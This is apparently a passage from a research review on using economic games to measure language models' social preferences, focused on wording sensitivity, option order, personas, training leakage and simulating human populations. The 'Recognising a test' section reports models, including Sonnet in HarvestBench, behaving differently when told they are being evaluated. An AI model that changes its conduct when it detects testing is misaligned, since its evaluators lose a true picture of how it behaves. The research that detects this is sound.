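A researcher testing reliability first has to decide which features of the prompt are irrelevant. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call two versions of a game payoff-equivalent if they differ only in the story and the names of the actions. They compare how often a model picks each action in the two versions. Their score is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the model always picks one action in the first version and always the other in the second.

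This definition is too broad for social preferences. It treats a game between friends as equivalent to the same game between business executives, but someone can reasonably care more about a friend's payoff. The table sorts common changes by whether they should affect a chooser with stable social preferences.

| Change to the prompt | Example | Should the choice change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonyms | "Allocate" instead of "divide" | No |
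| Labels and order | Swapping options A and B | No |
| Answer format | A list of amounts instead of any number | Only by rounding |
| Relationship | A friend instead of a business partner | Possibly |
| Persona or goal | "Try to maximise your own payoff" | Yes, if the model follows instructions |
| Payoffs | Each dollar given becomes $4 | Usually |

Only the first three rows test reliability. The line isn't perfectly sharp, since even a verb can hint at what the experimenter expects.

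Stable choices don't show that a model is responding to the payoffs. A model that always answered "A" would score 1 on the stability measure that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use, as long as "A" kept its meaning. Researchers also need to check that choices change when the payoffs do.

### Rewording the dictator game

Einwiller and colleagues criticise earlier dictator game studies for overlooking the system prompt and not testing slight changes in wording. They consider Ma's study of personas the closest to their own, but Ma did not test whether the results held under different system prompts.

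They wrote their ten neutral versions of the task by hand because they doubted that model-generated paraphrases would stay neutral. They then varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time, using eight versions of each. Of the eight system prompts, one was empty, three were short lines such as "You are a helpful assistant", and four were long prompts attributed to the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

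The short prompts made little difference except to Mixtral. DeepSeek's long prompt made the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models much more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt did not significantly change any model's behaviour. Einwiller and colleagues report these shifts in words and a plot, without giving numbers, and their descriptions sometimes conflict. For example, they list Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that barely changed across system prompts. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that system prompts can affect generosity than of how large the effect is.

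The Gemini model also reacted strongly to small changes in the task. It gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. It was far more generous when the unit was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, so no social preference can explain the difference.

The plots combine up to 100 replies from all ten wordings, so they don't show whether a model's replies vary with the wording or at random. For example, a model that gives $5 in a random half of its replies to each wording and $10 in the rest would have the same plot as a model that always gives $5 under five wordings and always gives $10 under the other five. Only the second model's average depends on the wording. With ten replies to each wording, Einwiller and colleagues have the data to tell these cases apart.

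### Answer formats and personas

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published studies and found little agreement on temperature, incentives or answer formats. Only four reported the proportion of invalid answers.

They then ran their own tests on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models made five decisions, one each in the dictator game, the public goods game and a game about risk, and one in each role of the ultimatum game. Each model gave 100 valid replies per decision without a persona and another 100 with each of 14 personas, which specified a gender, age, education level, ethnicity or occupation.

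Personas significantly changed the average decision in 35.7 percent of the 280 comparisons. Occupations had an effect more often (48.3 percent) than the other characteristics (26.3 percent). The smallest offer a model would accept changed in about half of the comparisons, but public goods contributions changed in only an eighth.

In a separate test without personas, Wang and colleagues found that replacing the open question with a list of 21 amounts significantly changed 11 of 20 averages (55 percent). The answer format gives the model no information about the players, yet changing it affected results at least as often as assigning a persona did.

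But these percentages count every statistically significant difference, whatever its size. DeepSeek's replies typically varied by about 3 points on a 100-point scale and Llama's by about 22. With 100 replies in each condition, and before any correction for multiple tests, the smallest significant shift would be about 1 point for DeepSeek and about 6 for Llama. Rounding also explains part of the format effect. GPT-4o always accepted an offer of $1 in the open format, but the list went up in steps of $5, so it had to give a different answer.

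Wang and colleagues also gave the models 25 budget decisions and scored how consistent their choices were. Personas had no significant effect on these scores. Putting all 25 decisions about sharing into one prompt, instead of presenting them one at a time, lowered Llama's score from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889. The scores of the two larger models stayed above 0.99. A high consistency score doesn't establish reliability, because a model could choose perfectly consistently under each wording and still give different amounts under different wordings.

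The paper ends with seven recommendations:

- Use the default temperature and fix the random seed.
- Avoid personas unless the research question requires them.
- Describe payment as in human experiments.
- Include examples and comprehension questions, especially for complex tasks.
- Ask multiple questions in turn.
- Use open answers where possible.
- Report the share of invalid replies.

These seven recommendations would make studies easier to compare, but none of them involves rewording the instructions. Studies that followed all seven could still share an accidental effect of wording.

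### Option order

Saponara and colleagues tested whether the SVO scores of eight models depended on the order of the nine options in each question. Reversing the order lowered the scores on average, even though the available payoffs stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4-Nano became less prosocial, while GPT-5.4 became more prosocial.

Scores also tended to be higher when the prompt asked the model to predict a participant's choice rather than make its own. The shift was small for most models, but with the options in the standard order, GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial. All the average scores stayed between 8° and 37°, which are both common scores among people. The usual cut-off for a prosocial score, 22.45°, is in the middle of that range, so a shift within it can change how a model is classified.

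Saponara and colleagues also found no relationship, on average, between a model's social value orientation (SVO) score and how it played the centipede game when the prompt assigned it no profile. With only eight models, they could probably have detected only a strong relationship.

The most direct test of position effects comes from a task about risk, not social preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter. In 170 menus, options A and B were the same investment, so a model without a position bias should give each letter the same probability. The score for each menu is

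1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)]

which is 1 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if the model always picks the same letter. Nine of the 12 models averaged below 0.1, which means that one letter typically got more than 95 percent of the probability.

Buchanan and Foster also tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives by adding a third investment with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. Nobody should want it, so it should not affect the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means the odds did not change. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6.

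All 12 models preferred an investment that was better on both counts, and their rankings rarely contradicted one another, so they were not choosing arbitrarily. Buchanan and Foster point out that a bias between identical investments costs nothing, and that the changes in odds affect the choice only when a model is nearly indifferent. But social preference experiments often look for the point of indifference, because it shows how much a chooser will give up for someone else. Position effects could therefore distort those estimates even if the models choose sensibly when one option is clearly better. Researchers still need to test whether the distortion is as large as in the risk task.

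Showing each menu in both orders helps, but it matters how the results are combined. Suppose a model's log-odds get a boost of 2 for whatever is in position A, and a boost of 1 for the allocation it prefers. It chooses the preferred allocation 95 percent of the time in position A and 27 percent of the time in position B. The average is 61 percent, although the model would choose it 73 percent of the time without the position bias. Buchanan and Foster avoid this problem by combining the log-odds:

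corrected difference = ½ × (log-odds of A over B − log-odds of A over B after swapping)

In this example, the log-odds are 3 before the swap and 1 after it, so the formula recovers the correct difference of 1. Averaging the choices instead would make the model's preference look weaker than it is.

### Giving models human profiles

Saponara and colleagues used SVO scores to give the models personas, although the scores were an unreliable measure of the models' own preferences. They took 56 sets of answers to the SVO questions from an experiment with people and assigned each set to the models in turn. The prompt listed the six choices, gave the resulting score and a label for it, and told the model to act accordingly in the centipede game. The researchers then averaged each model's choices, weighting each profile as in the human sample.

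The human data cover two versions of the game, with 164 people in one and 162 in the other. If both players pass at every opportunity, they get nothing in the zero-end version and split the final pot equally in the fair-end version. For each version, Saponara and colleagues averaged the gap between the model's and the humans' probability of taking the money over the six decision points.

| Version | Average error without profiles | Average error with profiles | Average reduction per model |
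| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair-end | 0.46 | 0.28 | 36% |
| Zero-end | 0.32 | 0.24 | 25% |

More prosocial profiles generally made the models less likely to take the money. At the third decision in the fair-end version, the fitted probability of taking fell from 78 percent for a score of 0° to 35 percent for 37°. The exception was the last decision in the zero-end version, where prosocial profiles made taking slightly more likely. This makes sense because passing at that point leaves both players with nothing, so taking helps them both.

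Most of the models still did not play much like people. In the zero-end version, a random player who took the money with 50 percent probability at every point would have matched the human data better than every model except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini. In the fair-end version, five of the eight models matched the human data better than the random player did.

The random player does well partly because its choices are never extreme. If people take the money 40 percent of the time at a given decision point, the random player, which takes half the time, is wrong by 10 percentage points, while a model that always takes is wrong by 60. Without profiles, most models almost always took or almost always passed at many decision points. Averaging over 56 different profiles makes their play less extreme, which could reduce the error even if the profiles predicted behaviour poorly. Assigning 56 profiles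 unrelated to social preferences would show how much of the improvement comes from this averaging.

The prompt also makes it difficult to tell whether the models inferred from the six choices how a person would play or responded only to the label. Leaving out the score and the label would distinguish these possibilities.

GPT-5.4-Mini's results show the risk of judging a model only by how closely it matches people. When given profiles, it came closest to people in the fair-end version, with an error of about 0.1. But it had less than a 23 percent chance of passing the comprehension test from the human experiment, and it almost always got a simple question about one player's payoff wrong.

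Without profiles, the models' choices hardly changed when Saponara and colleagues swapped the names of the players or the actions, which is good evidence of reliability. But most models also played the two versions in much the same way even though the payoffs at the end differed, while people responded to the difference. This insensitivity to payoffs is a separate problem from sensitivity to labels.

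Saponara and colleagues seem right to conclude that SVO profiles can be useful in simulations even if the models have no stable social preferences of their own.

### Rewording strategic games

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested three descriptions of a bluffing game. Each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have a number at least that high, and the other player can challenge the claim. The experiment is a clear test of wording, though bluffing isn't a measure of social preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini each played ten games against themselves under each description, or 60 games and 1,200 moves in total. The table shows how often they bluffed when their number was 3 or lower.

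| Description of the game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrative | 59% | 8% |
| Formal | 59% | 67% |
| Payoffs only | 58% | 65% |

Changing the wording had almost no effect on one model but increased the other's bluffing roughly eightfold. Pechon-Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the three descriptions were not perfectly equivalent. Only the narrative version used the word "bluff", and the other two made the range of permitted claims more prominent.

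These figures are corrected. The first release of the paper reported that rewording eliminated bluffing in both models, but the analysis had counted missing data as zero. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software also recorded empty replies as defections. This affected 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Kimi K2, which had often used up its word limit before answering, and made the model look much less cooperative than its actual answers were.

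Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues compare two stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends. They reconstructed their data from charts in Lorè and Heydari's study of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, rather than running the models themselves. The comparison covers 7,200 decisions in four games, with 300 for each combination of model, game and story.

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of the 300 business decisions and 296 of the 300 decisions between friends. LLaMA 2 went from 10 to 274, and GPT-3.5 from 26 to 97. Across all four games, the story with friends raised cooperation by an average of 44 percentage points. (The paper's headline figure is 31 points because it deliberately shrinks the differences by 30 percent as a cautious test.)

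These models are old, and the comparison tests more than reliability, because a friend is a different kind of counterpart and the prompt also described the friends as aiming for compromise, which is close to an instruction to cooperate. Still, the result shows that a cooperation rate from one story can't be used as a measure of a model's general willingness to cooperate.

### Stable results and human framing effects

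Leng and Yuan repeated their experiments with GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B at a temperature of 0.8 instead of 0.2 and found little change in distributional preferences or reciprocity. This suggests that many of the models' leanings were strong, since a mild one would probably have looked much weaker at 0.8. But changing the temperature doesn't change the prompt, so this doesn't test whether the leanings would persist if the prompt were reworded.

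Leng and Yuan also gave the models personas based on people from an earlier human experiment. Demographic details had no significant effect, unlike in the study by Wang and colleagues, which used other models and games. Statements about strategy, such as trying to maximise one's own payoff, shifted choices in the expected direction. Averaged over all these personas, the results resembled those without personas, although GPT-4 became more self-interested and LLaMA 3 70B less so. However, dropping the request for step-by-step reasoning did shift preferences.

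A defender of these experiments could also point out that wording affects people. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma depended on whether the game's name suggested a community or a market. In List's dictator games, far fewer people gave money when they could also take it. If such effects ruled out measuring social preferences in language models, they would also rule it out in people.

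A community and a market suggest different norms, and a person may care about following them, which is a good reason not to demand perfect stability from models. But this doesn't excuse every effect, because it's much harder to find a norm that distinguishes "BTC" from "Bitcoin", or the first position in a list from the second.

Hundreds of human participants may also react to an odd phrase in different ways that partly cancel out, whereas a thousand replies from one model can all share the same peculiar reaction.

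### What a study should report

The statistical solution is to treat wordings as part of the sample. Suppose a researcher uses W wordings and collects R replies to each. Let s₁ be the standard deviation of the average result across wordings, and s₂ the standard deviation of replies to the same wording. The standard error of the overall average is then

√[s₁²/W + s₂²/(W × R)]

If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points both between wordings and between replies to the same wording, 100 replies to one wording give a standard error of about 10 points, while ten replies to each of ten wordings give about 3.3. With only one wording, the researcher can't estimate the error due to wording or reduce it by collecting more replies. The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the reasonable ways to describe the game, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results.

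A study should test every model with the same set of wordings and with reversed option orders, show the results for each, and report the spread across rewordings beside the difference between models. In the bluffing experiment by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, a paper that used only the narrative description would have reported that Claude Haiku bluffed 51 percentage points more often than GPT-4o-mini. With the formal description, GPT-4o-mini bluffed about 9 points more often, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

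## Which assumptions of the human laboratory hold for a model

An economist who interprets a gift in the dictator game as a social preference relies on several premises about the person who gave it:

1. The choice costs the chooser something.
2. It affects someone else.
3. The chooser understands the game.
4. The chooser does not know the experiment or its usual results.
5. The instructions leave nothing relevant for the chooser to guess.
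6. The choice is the chooser's own.
7. If the results are supposed to describe a population, the choices resemble a sample from it.

Human experiments don't fully satisfy these premises either. Levitt and List argued in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007) that people's choices depend not only on money but also on how closely others are watching, the context of the decision, and how researchers select participants and tasks. The failure of a premise for a language model is therefore a serious objection only if the premise fails worse than it does for people, or in a way that researchers can't correct.

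### A cost to the chooser

A model receives no real payoff from a game, and Leng and Yuan concede that models have no personal motivations and no understanding of compensation. Researchers don't agree on whether to mention money in the prompt. Of the 12 published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described a hypothetical payment, six did not, and two described one only for some tasks.

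Leng and Yuan varied the imaginary participant's income and, over a very wide range, the dollar value of points. The weights that GPT-4, LLaMA 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B placed on self-interest, competition, difference aversion and social welfare barely changed. The only noticeable difference was that GPT-4 and Mixtral were slightly more self-interested at the lowest income.

The models' stable choices across different dollar values per point look like a sign of stable preferences, but they could also mean that the models ignored the money. In the standard choice rule, the log-odds of picking the better option are proportional to the difference in utility. Suppose utility is measured in dollars and a chooser picks the better option 60 percent of the time when 100 points are worth $1. The same chooser would pick it 50.1 percent of the time at one cent per 100 points, and practically always at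 $100. Unless the models' choices were extremely precise to begin with, their stable results suggest that they were responding to the points as numbers.

People don't follow this formula over such a wide range either, and researchers dispute how much stakes matter to them. Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics* explains that in Levitt and List's economic model, money becomes more important relative to morality as the stakes rise, so experiments with small stakes may overstate altruism. Some language models did change their ultimatum offers when the sum grew.

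The best reply is that a choice is a sacrifice in a functional sense, even without money, if the chooser would normally take the higher payoff but gives it up when doing so helps someone. Researchers can check whether a model normally takes the higher payoff by using menus in which only its own payoff differs. Leng and Yuan's grid contains 48 of these. Researchers can also build the sacrifice into a task. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will accept a loss to avoid killing animals in a game that scores them on other things. Results like these can show that a model trades one quantity for another, which is enough to predict its choices but not to claim that it minds the loss.

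### Someone on the receiving end

The other player in a prompt is usually fictional, so nobody is better off when a model is generous. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an exception, a trust game designed to measure people's trust in AI. People in several countries played as senders, with an AI as the receiver, and could convert their points into a cash bonus. The researchers did not fix the AI's answer in advance, so its decision changed what a real person earned. But the AI had nothing to gain from the points it kept, so the experiment met the assumption that the choice affects someone else but not the assumption that being generous means giving something up.

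The description of the other player can greatly affect a model's choices, even when that player is fictional. *Social Priors* (2026) examines how prosocial and antisocial descriptions of AI users in training affect a model's later choices. In its $10 trust game, after ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, models trained on the antisocial descriptions sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to someone described as an AI-assistant user. Models trained on the prosocial descriptions sent about $8.60 to both. The two groups of models expected almost the same return from the AI-assistant user ($14.90 and $15.20), so expectations probably don't explain why one group sent so much less.

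One argument for using fictional counterparts is that a deployed model also gets information about the people it affects only through text, so fiction is less of a departure from its normal situation than it would be for a person in a laboratory. Researchers could test whether a real recipient changes the model's choices by promising to pay one in half of the prompts, and keeping the promise. If the choices were the same in both halves, the lack of a real recipient would matter less for predicting behaviour. However, the model can't verify the promise, whereas people in a laboratory can sometimes see the other participants.

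### Understanding the game

Researchers rarely give models the comprehension quiz that human participants often have to pass. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of the 12 studies they reviewed had no worked examples or comprehension questions, perhaps because the games seemed simple. Leaving these out can be a mistake even with recent models. When Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the quiz from a human centipede game experiment, most had success rates above 97 percent, but three had rates below 23 percent.

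Saponara and colleagues kept the three models in the analysis because the models might still respond sensibly to a personality profile. This is reasonable for testing whether profiles change behaviour, but it would be a poor way to measure preferences, because a model that misreads the payoffs isn't making the trade-off the researcher wants to measure.

Excluding invalid answers can also distort the results. Wang and colleagues discarded refusals, badly formatted replies and impossible amounts, then repeated the question until they had enough valid answers. This did little harm in their budget tasks, where only one of 800 simulations contained invalid answers. But some models in earlier studies refused to play because, as AIs, they could not accept tokens as payment. Suppose a model would give half in 60 of 100 replies and nothing in the other 40, but 20 of those 40 become refusals. Then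 60 of the 80 valid replies, or 75 percent, would give half. Ma kept as few as 5 percent of one model's replies, so this bias could be very large.

A model can also answer questions about the rules correctly and then not use the rules when it chooses. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that models cooperated more when a game had no definite end than when it had one, so information about the game's length had some effect on their choices. But their choices did not depend on which round they were in, and they did not defect in the last round. A quiz question about the number of rounds would probably not detect this.

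The better check is to change a payoff or a rule and see whether the model's choices change in a sensible direction. Most models can probably pass this check in a one-shot dictator game. Results from longer games deserve more suspicion.

### Familiarity with the experiment

The models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the standard games and their results, so a model might give away 30 percent of the money because it has learned that people do, without weighing anyone's payoff.

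The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain when this kind of overlap, called training leakage, makes a model look better at prediction than it is. Let q₀ be the probability that a given text was in the training data, and q₁ the same probability once we know that the researcher chose that text for the test. The bias depends on how

q₁/q₀ − 1

varies with the model's accuracy across texts. If researchers tend to choose texts that the model has already seen, and the model does better on those, its measured accuracy is too high. For example, suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 published experiments, 60 of which were in its training data. If its average error is 5 percentage points on those 60 and 15 on the rest, the overall average is 9 points, but the researcher should expect an error of 15 on a new experiment. Ludwig and colleagues say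 that researchers can prevent leakage by choosing the model and the prediction exercise carefully. One way is to predict results that did not exist when training ended.

Some evidence suggests that models don't simply repeat published results. Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict how people had played dictator games, and its predictions were no more accurate for papers published before its 2021 training cutoff than for later ones. The models Horton and colleagues tested didn't reproduce Charness and Rabin's published results.

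A model could still recognise the type of game and give a standard answer. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* proposes a hypothesis of this kind, based on level-k reasoning. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players, a level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, and so on. Under this hypothesis, training fixes a level for each category of game, and the model plays at that level throughout.

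Researchers can test whether a model recognizes a game by disguising it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) notes that models often find the equilibrium in classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma. When the paper replaced these games with random payoff tables that had no name or story, accuracy was 34 percent with two options per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Larger tables are harder to solve, so unfamiliarity isn't the only reason for the low scores. The test also measures skill at solving games rather than concern for others, but a model that can't work out an unfamiliar game may well rely on memory in a familiar one.

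A model may recognise a game from its payoffs even when the prompt doesn't name it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that never mentions prisoners and calls the two options blue and yellow, but the payoffs are still those of a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt also instructs the model to maximise its own payoff over 100 rounds, so its choices wouldn't be good evidence of a social preference even if it didn't recognise the game.

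*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more systematic test. It describes the same payoffs in several ways and fits a statistical model that predicts the language model's choices from the payoffs under some of the descriptions. It then checks whether this statistical model predicts choices under a new description as accurately as one fitted directly to that description. If it is nearly as accurate, the language model responds to the payoffs in much the same way under the old and new descriptions. In Cook and colleagues' currency-trading game, some language models' offers fell sharply when the story changed, which suggests that these models would do badly on this test.

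*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* argues against the memory explanation. Its models played the prisoner's dilemma against other language models, and there was no literature on such matches for them to remember. This makes it unlikely that they copied a sequence of moves, but they could still have remembered general advice, such as to cooperate first and then copy the opponent.

### Recognising a test

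A model may also behave differently because it detects that somebody is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the activations of six models contain information about whether a prompt comes from an evaluation or ordinary use. In each model's best layer, a simple classifier ranked a random evaluation prompt above a random ordinary one more than 70 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. The classifier might have relied on differences in style, and its success doesn't show that the models used this information when they answered.

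The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which altering models' internal awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing written statements of awareness had little or no effect on the models' answers.

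In *HarvestBench*, which is closer to an economic game, the share of animals that Anthropic's Sonnet model killed fell from 19 to 10 percent when it was told that it was being evaluated and its actions recorded. The same message had no significant effect on the smaller Haiku model. Telling the models that the treatment of animals was part of the score had a much larger effect, and both then killed less than 1 percent.

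Guessing the purpose of the test is a bigger problem for the dictator game than for *HarvestBench*, because a prompt about sharing $100 with a stranger makes that purpose obvious. Human dictators can also guess what the experimenter is studying, and Levitt and List's point about scrutiny applies to them too. But unlike a model, they have to give up money to make a good impression.

### Facts the model has to guess

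Gui and Toubia (2023) argue against blinded prompts in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, and they tested the argument on simulated shoppers. They asked GPT-4o mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. In separate prompts, they asked it to fill in details they had left out, including what the customer had paid last time and what a competing product cost. The higher the price they set, the higher the model's estimates of both.

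In a real experiment, a randomly chosen price can't change what a customer paid last month. Simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell, which is implausible. Among 991 people who took a similar survey, purchases fell steadily as the price rose.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. They call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it turns two questions with different correct answers into the same prompt. A prompt about a product priced at $5 could be asking either of these:

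- P(purchase | do(price = $5)), the probability of a purchase if an experimenter sets the price at $5.
- P(purchase | price = $5), the probability of a purchase in shops where the price happens to be $5.

No model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly with a single reply. Because most training data describe the world as it is, a model may well answer the second question when the researcher meant the first.

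The same thing could happen in games about social preferences. When Leng and Yuan raised a participant's income, they may also have changed the age, job or family that the model associated with that person. GPT-4 and Mixtral made slightly more self-interested choices at the lowest income, which any of these might explain.

Specifying more facts, the obvious solution, can create new problems. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, although real shoppers often compare prices less closely. Adding personal characteristics to the prompt made the predictions more accurate at first, then less.

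Gui and Toubia instead recommend an unblinded prompt that also explains how the experimenter chose the price. This reduced the average error in every GPT model they tested, by 1 percent to more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o mini, the error in the predicted probability of a purchase fell from 53 to 40 percentage points, which is still very large. Training the model on human survey answers reduced the error to 13 points, or 11 when both the training and test prompts described the experiment. As in Saponara and colleagues' comparison, the unblinded prompt also changed the model's role, here from customer to expert forecaster, so the improvement without training isn't due to unblinding alone.

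Unblinding is a risky solution for measuring a model's own social preferences. The more researchers explain about the experiment, the easier it is for the model to give the answer that looks good, as when *HarvestBench* mentioned that it was scoring the treatment of animals. As a compromise, researchers could use Gui and Toubia's fill-in-the-blank questions to check what the model assumes, asking in separate prompts how rich the recipient is or whether the players will meet again. If the answers differ between versions of the game, researchers can specify those facts without revealing the study's purpose. The model's answers might not match what it assumes when it plays, but large differences between versions would still be a useful warning.

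People also fill in missing details, and Chicago Booth notes that researchers can't control the context participants bring. Random assignment balances this context across groups, but not what people infer from the treatment itself. For example, participants could have inferred a different norm from List's option to take money.

### Whose choice it is

Researchers have used the same games to ask models for quite different things, and the replies are evidence of different things too.

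| Request | Example | What the reply can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose without a detailed character | Zhang and colleagues' "decision maker" | The model's default behaviour |
| Play a person | Leng and Yuan's "lab experiment participant" | How the model portrays a participant |
| Predict people | Capraro and colleagues' 1,000 residents of a country | What the model expects of people |
| Act for a user | Araujo and Uhlig's adviser | How the model handles someone else's money |

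When a prompt calls the model a "decision maker", it isn't always clear whether the model should answer as an AI or as a person. Brookins and DeBacker removed some of this ambiguity by telling GPT-3.5 that it was an undergraduate. This made the comparison with student participants fairer but the answers less informative about the model itself.

Capraro and colleagues studied only predictions. In the standard dictator games, GPT-4 predicted an average gift of 42.4 percent, about 12 percentage points too high, and it overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 experiments. Its predicted distribution also differed from the human one:

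| Gift | GPT-4's prediction | Actual share of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at all three amounts but badly overestimated how many people give everything away. It also underestimated how many give half, though this might partly come from the coding. When GPT-4 gave a single number for a range of gifts, Capraro and colleagues spread it evenly over the range, so a prediction that many people would give "about half" could have been recorded as a lower peak at half.

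These predictions are not GPT-4's own preferences. When it played the dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, it gave almost exactly half of every sum, yet it predicted that more than a fifth of people would give nothing. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a model can predict selfish choices that it rarely makes.

When a model plays on behalf of a user, the user bears the cost of what it gives away. If it gives away half of the user's money, it could be failing to do its job as much as showing generosity. The appropriate split also depends on what the user wants. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* therefore examines whether people apply different norms to an AI and to a human who play the dictator and ultimatum games on their behalf.

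The best way to deal with this premise is to give the model the same game with each of the four requests. If its choices agreed, it would matter less how the model had interpreted its role. Researchers can't assume the choices will agree, because in Cook and colleagues' game Mistral Small 3.1 made very different offers when advising the dictator than when playing the dictator.

### From one model to a population

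The last premise matters only to researchers who want to use models in place of people. Mei and colleagues published an influential comparison of models with people in 2024. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) reuses their descriptions of the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and of a risk game in which players open boxes, one of which contains a bomb.

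Mei and colleagues used a form of the Turing test to compare models with people. Wang and colleagues, who apply the test to a different measure, draw one answer at random from the model and one from the human data, then check which is more common among people. The model passes if its answer is at least as common as the human one in more than half of the draws.

A model can pass this test without resembling a population. In the human data that Capraro and colleagues collected, the most common choice is to give nothing, followed by giving half. A model that always gave nothing would never lose a comparison, and one that always gave half would lose only to people who gave nothing, about 35 percent of the time, so it would pass comfortably. A perfect copy of the human distribution would lose exactly as often as it won. A model that always gives the same typical answer can therefore do better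 than one that reproduces the full range of human behaviour.

A model can also match the human median without reproducing the variation among people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) includes a game in which participants could share up to 30 cents with a character presented as either "Bayesian" or "egalitarian". The median person gave the Bayesian nothing and the egalitarian 15 cents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same medians but gave exactly those amounts every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every gift to one character is larger than every gift to the other, the effect of the character was 0.42 for people and 1 for Claude. A researcher who used Claude to plan a human experiment would correctly predict the direction of the effect but recruit far too few participants, because the effect in people is much harder to detect. GPT-4o gave both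 characters a median of 15 cents, so a researcher who used it would have expected almost no effect.

This lack of variety isn't new. *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) notes that the model in Brookins and DeBacker's study never kept all the money, although a substantial share of people do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that differences between models and people have persisted across new generations of models and new ways of prompting. It describes models as fairer than people in the dictator and ultimatum games. That is true of many models, but DeepSeek-R1, a newer one, differed from people in the opposite direction, giving almost nothing in Polachek and colleagues' tests.

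Some differences between people and models appear only over time. In the public goods game in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, people's contributions declined over the rounds, while the models' stayed flat or rose. An average over all the rounds could hide this difference.

Researchers usually propose adding the missing variety by giving the model many different profiles or asking it to predict a distribution. Saponara and colleagues' profiles brought models closer to people, and GPT-4's predictions had peaks in the right places. However, Gui and Toubia cite a study of 11 behavioural economics experiments in which simulations predicted individual answers accurately but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects. Researchers simulating an experiment therefore need to check the effect they care about against human data.

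A larger human sample gives a better picture of how people vary, even when it doesn't represent the wider population, but more replies from a single model only show more about that model.

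## Whether game results predict behaviour in other settings

A single game result is usually weak evidence of a language model's social preferences. A model that gives away half the money might be following a convention, drawing on published experiments or reacting to the verb "divide". The evidence is stronger if researchers can use one set of choices to estimate how much weight the model puts on another player's payoff, and the estimate predicts what the model does in a task with different rules, wording and payoffs. The estimate then describes something stable about the model, whether or not "preference" is the right word for it. If the prediction fails, calling the model altruistic only summarises its answers to one kind of question.

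Researchers can test three kinds of prediction, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others:

- From one elicitation task to another, such as from a dictator game to a menu of fixed allocations.
- From elicitation tasks to strategic games, such as a public goods game.
- From games to practical tasks, such as negotiating a price for a customer.

The best tests use tasks in which the same preference calls for different actions. If the tasks all used lists of amounts, a model that habitually picked the middle option would appear to have a stable concern for equality.

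### How well games predict what people do

People who give something up to benefit others in one game tend to do so in other games. In 2014, Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand called this general tendency a "cooperative phenotype". Other researchers have since found, in several populations, that people's choices in the dictator game, trust game, public goods game and prisoner's dilemma are correlated. Among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, cooperation was also stable across settings and over time.

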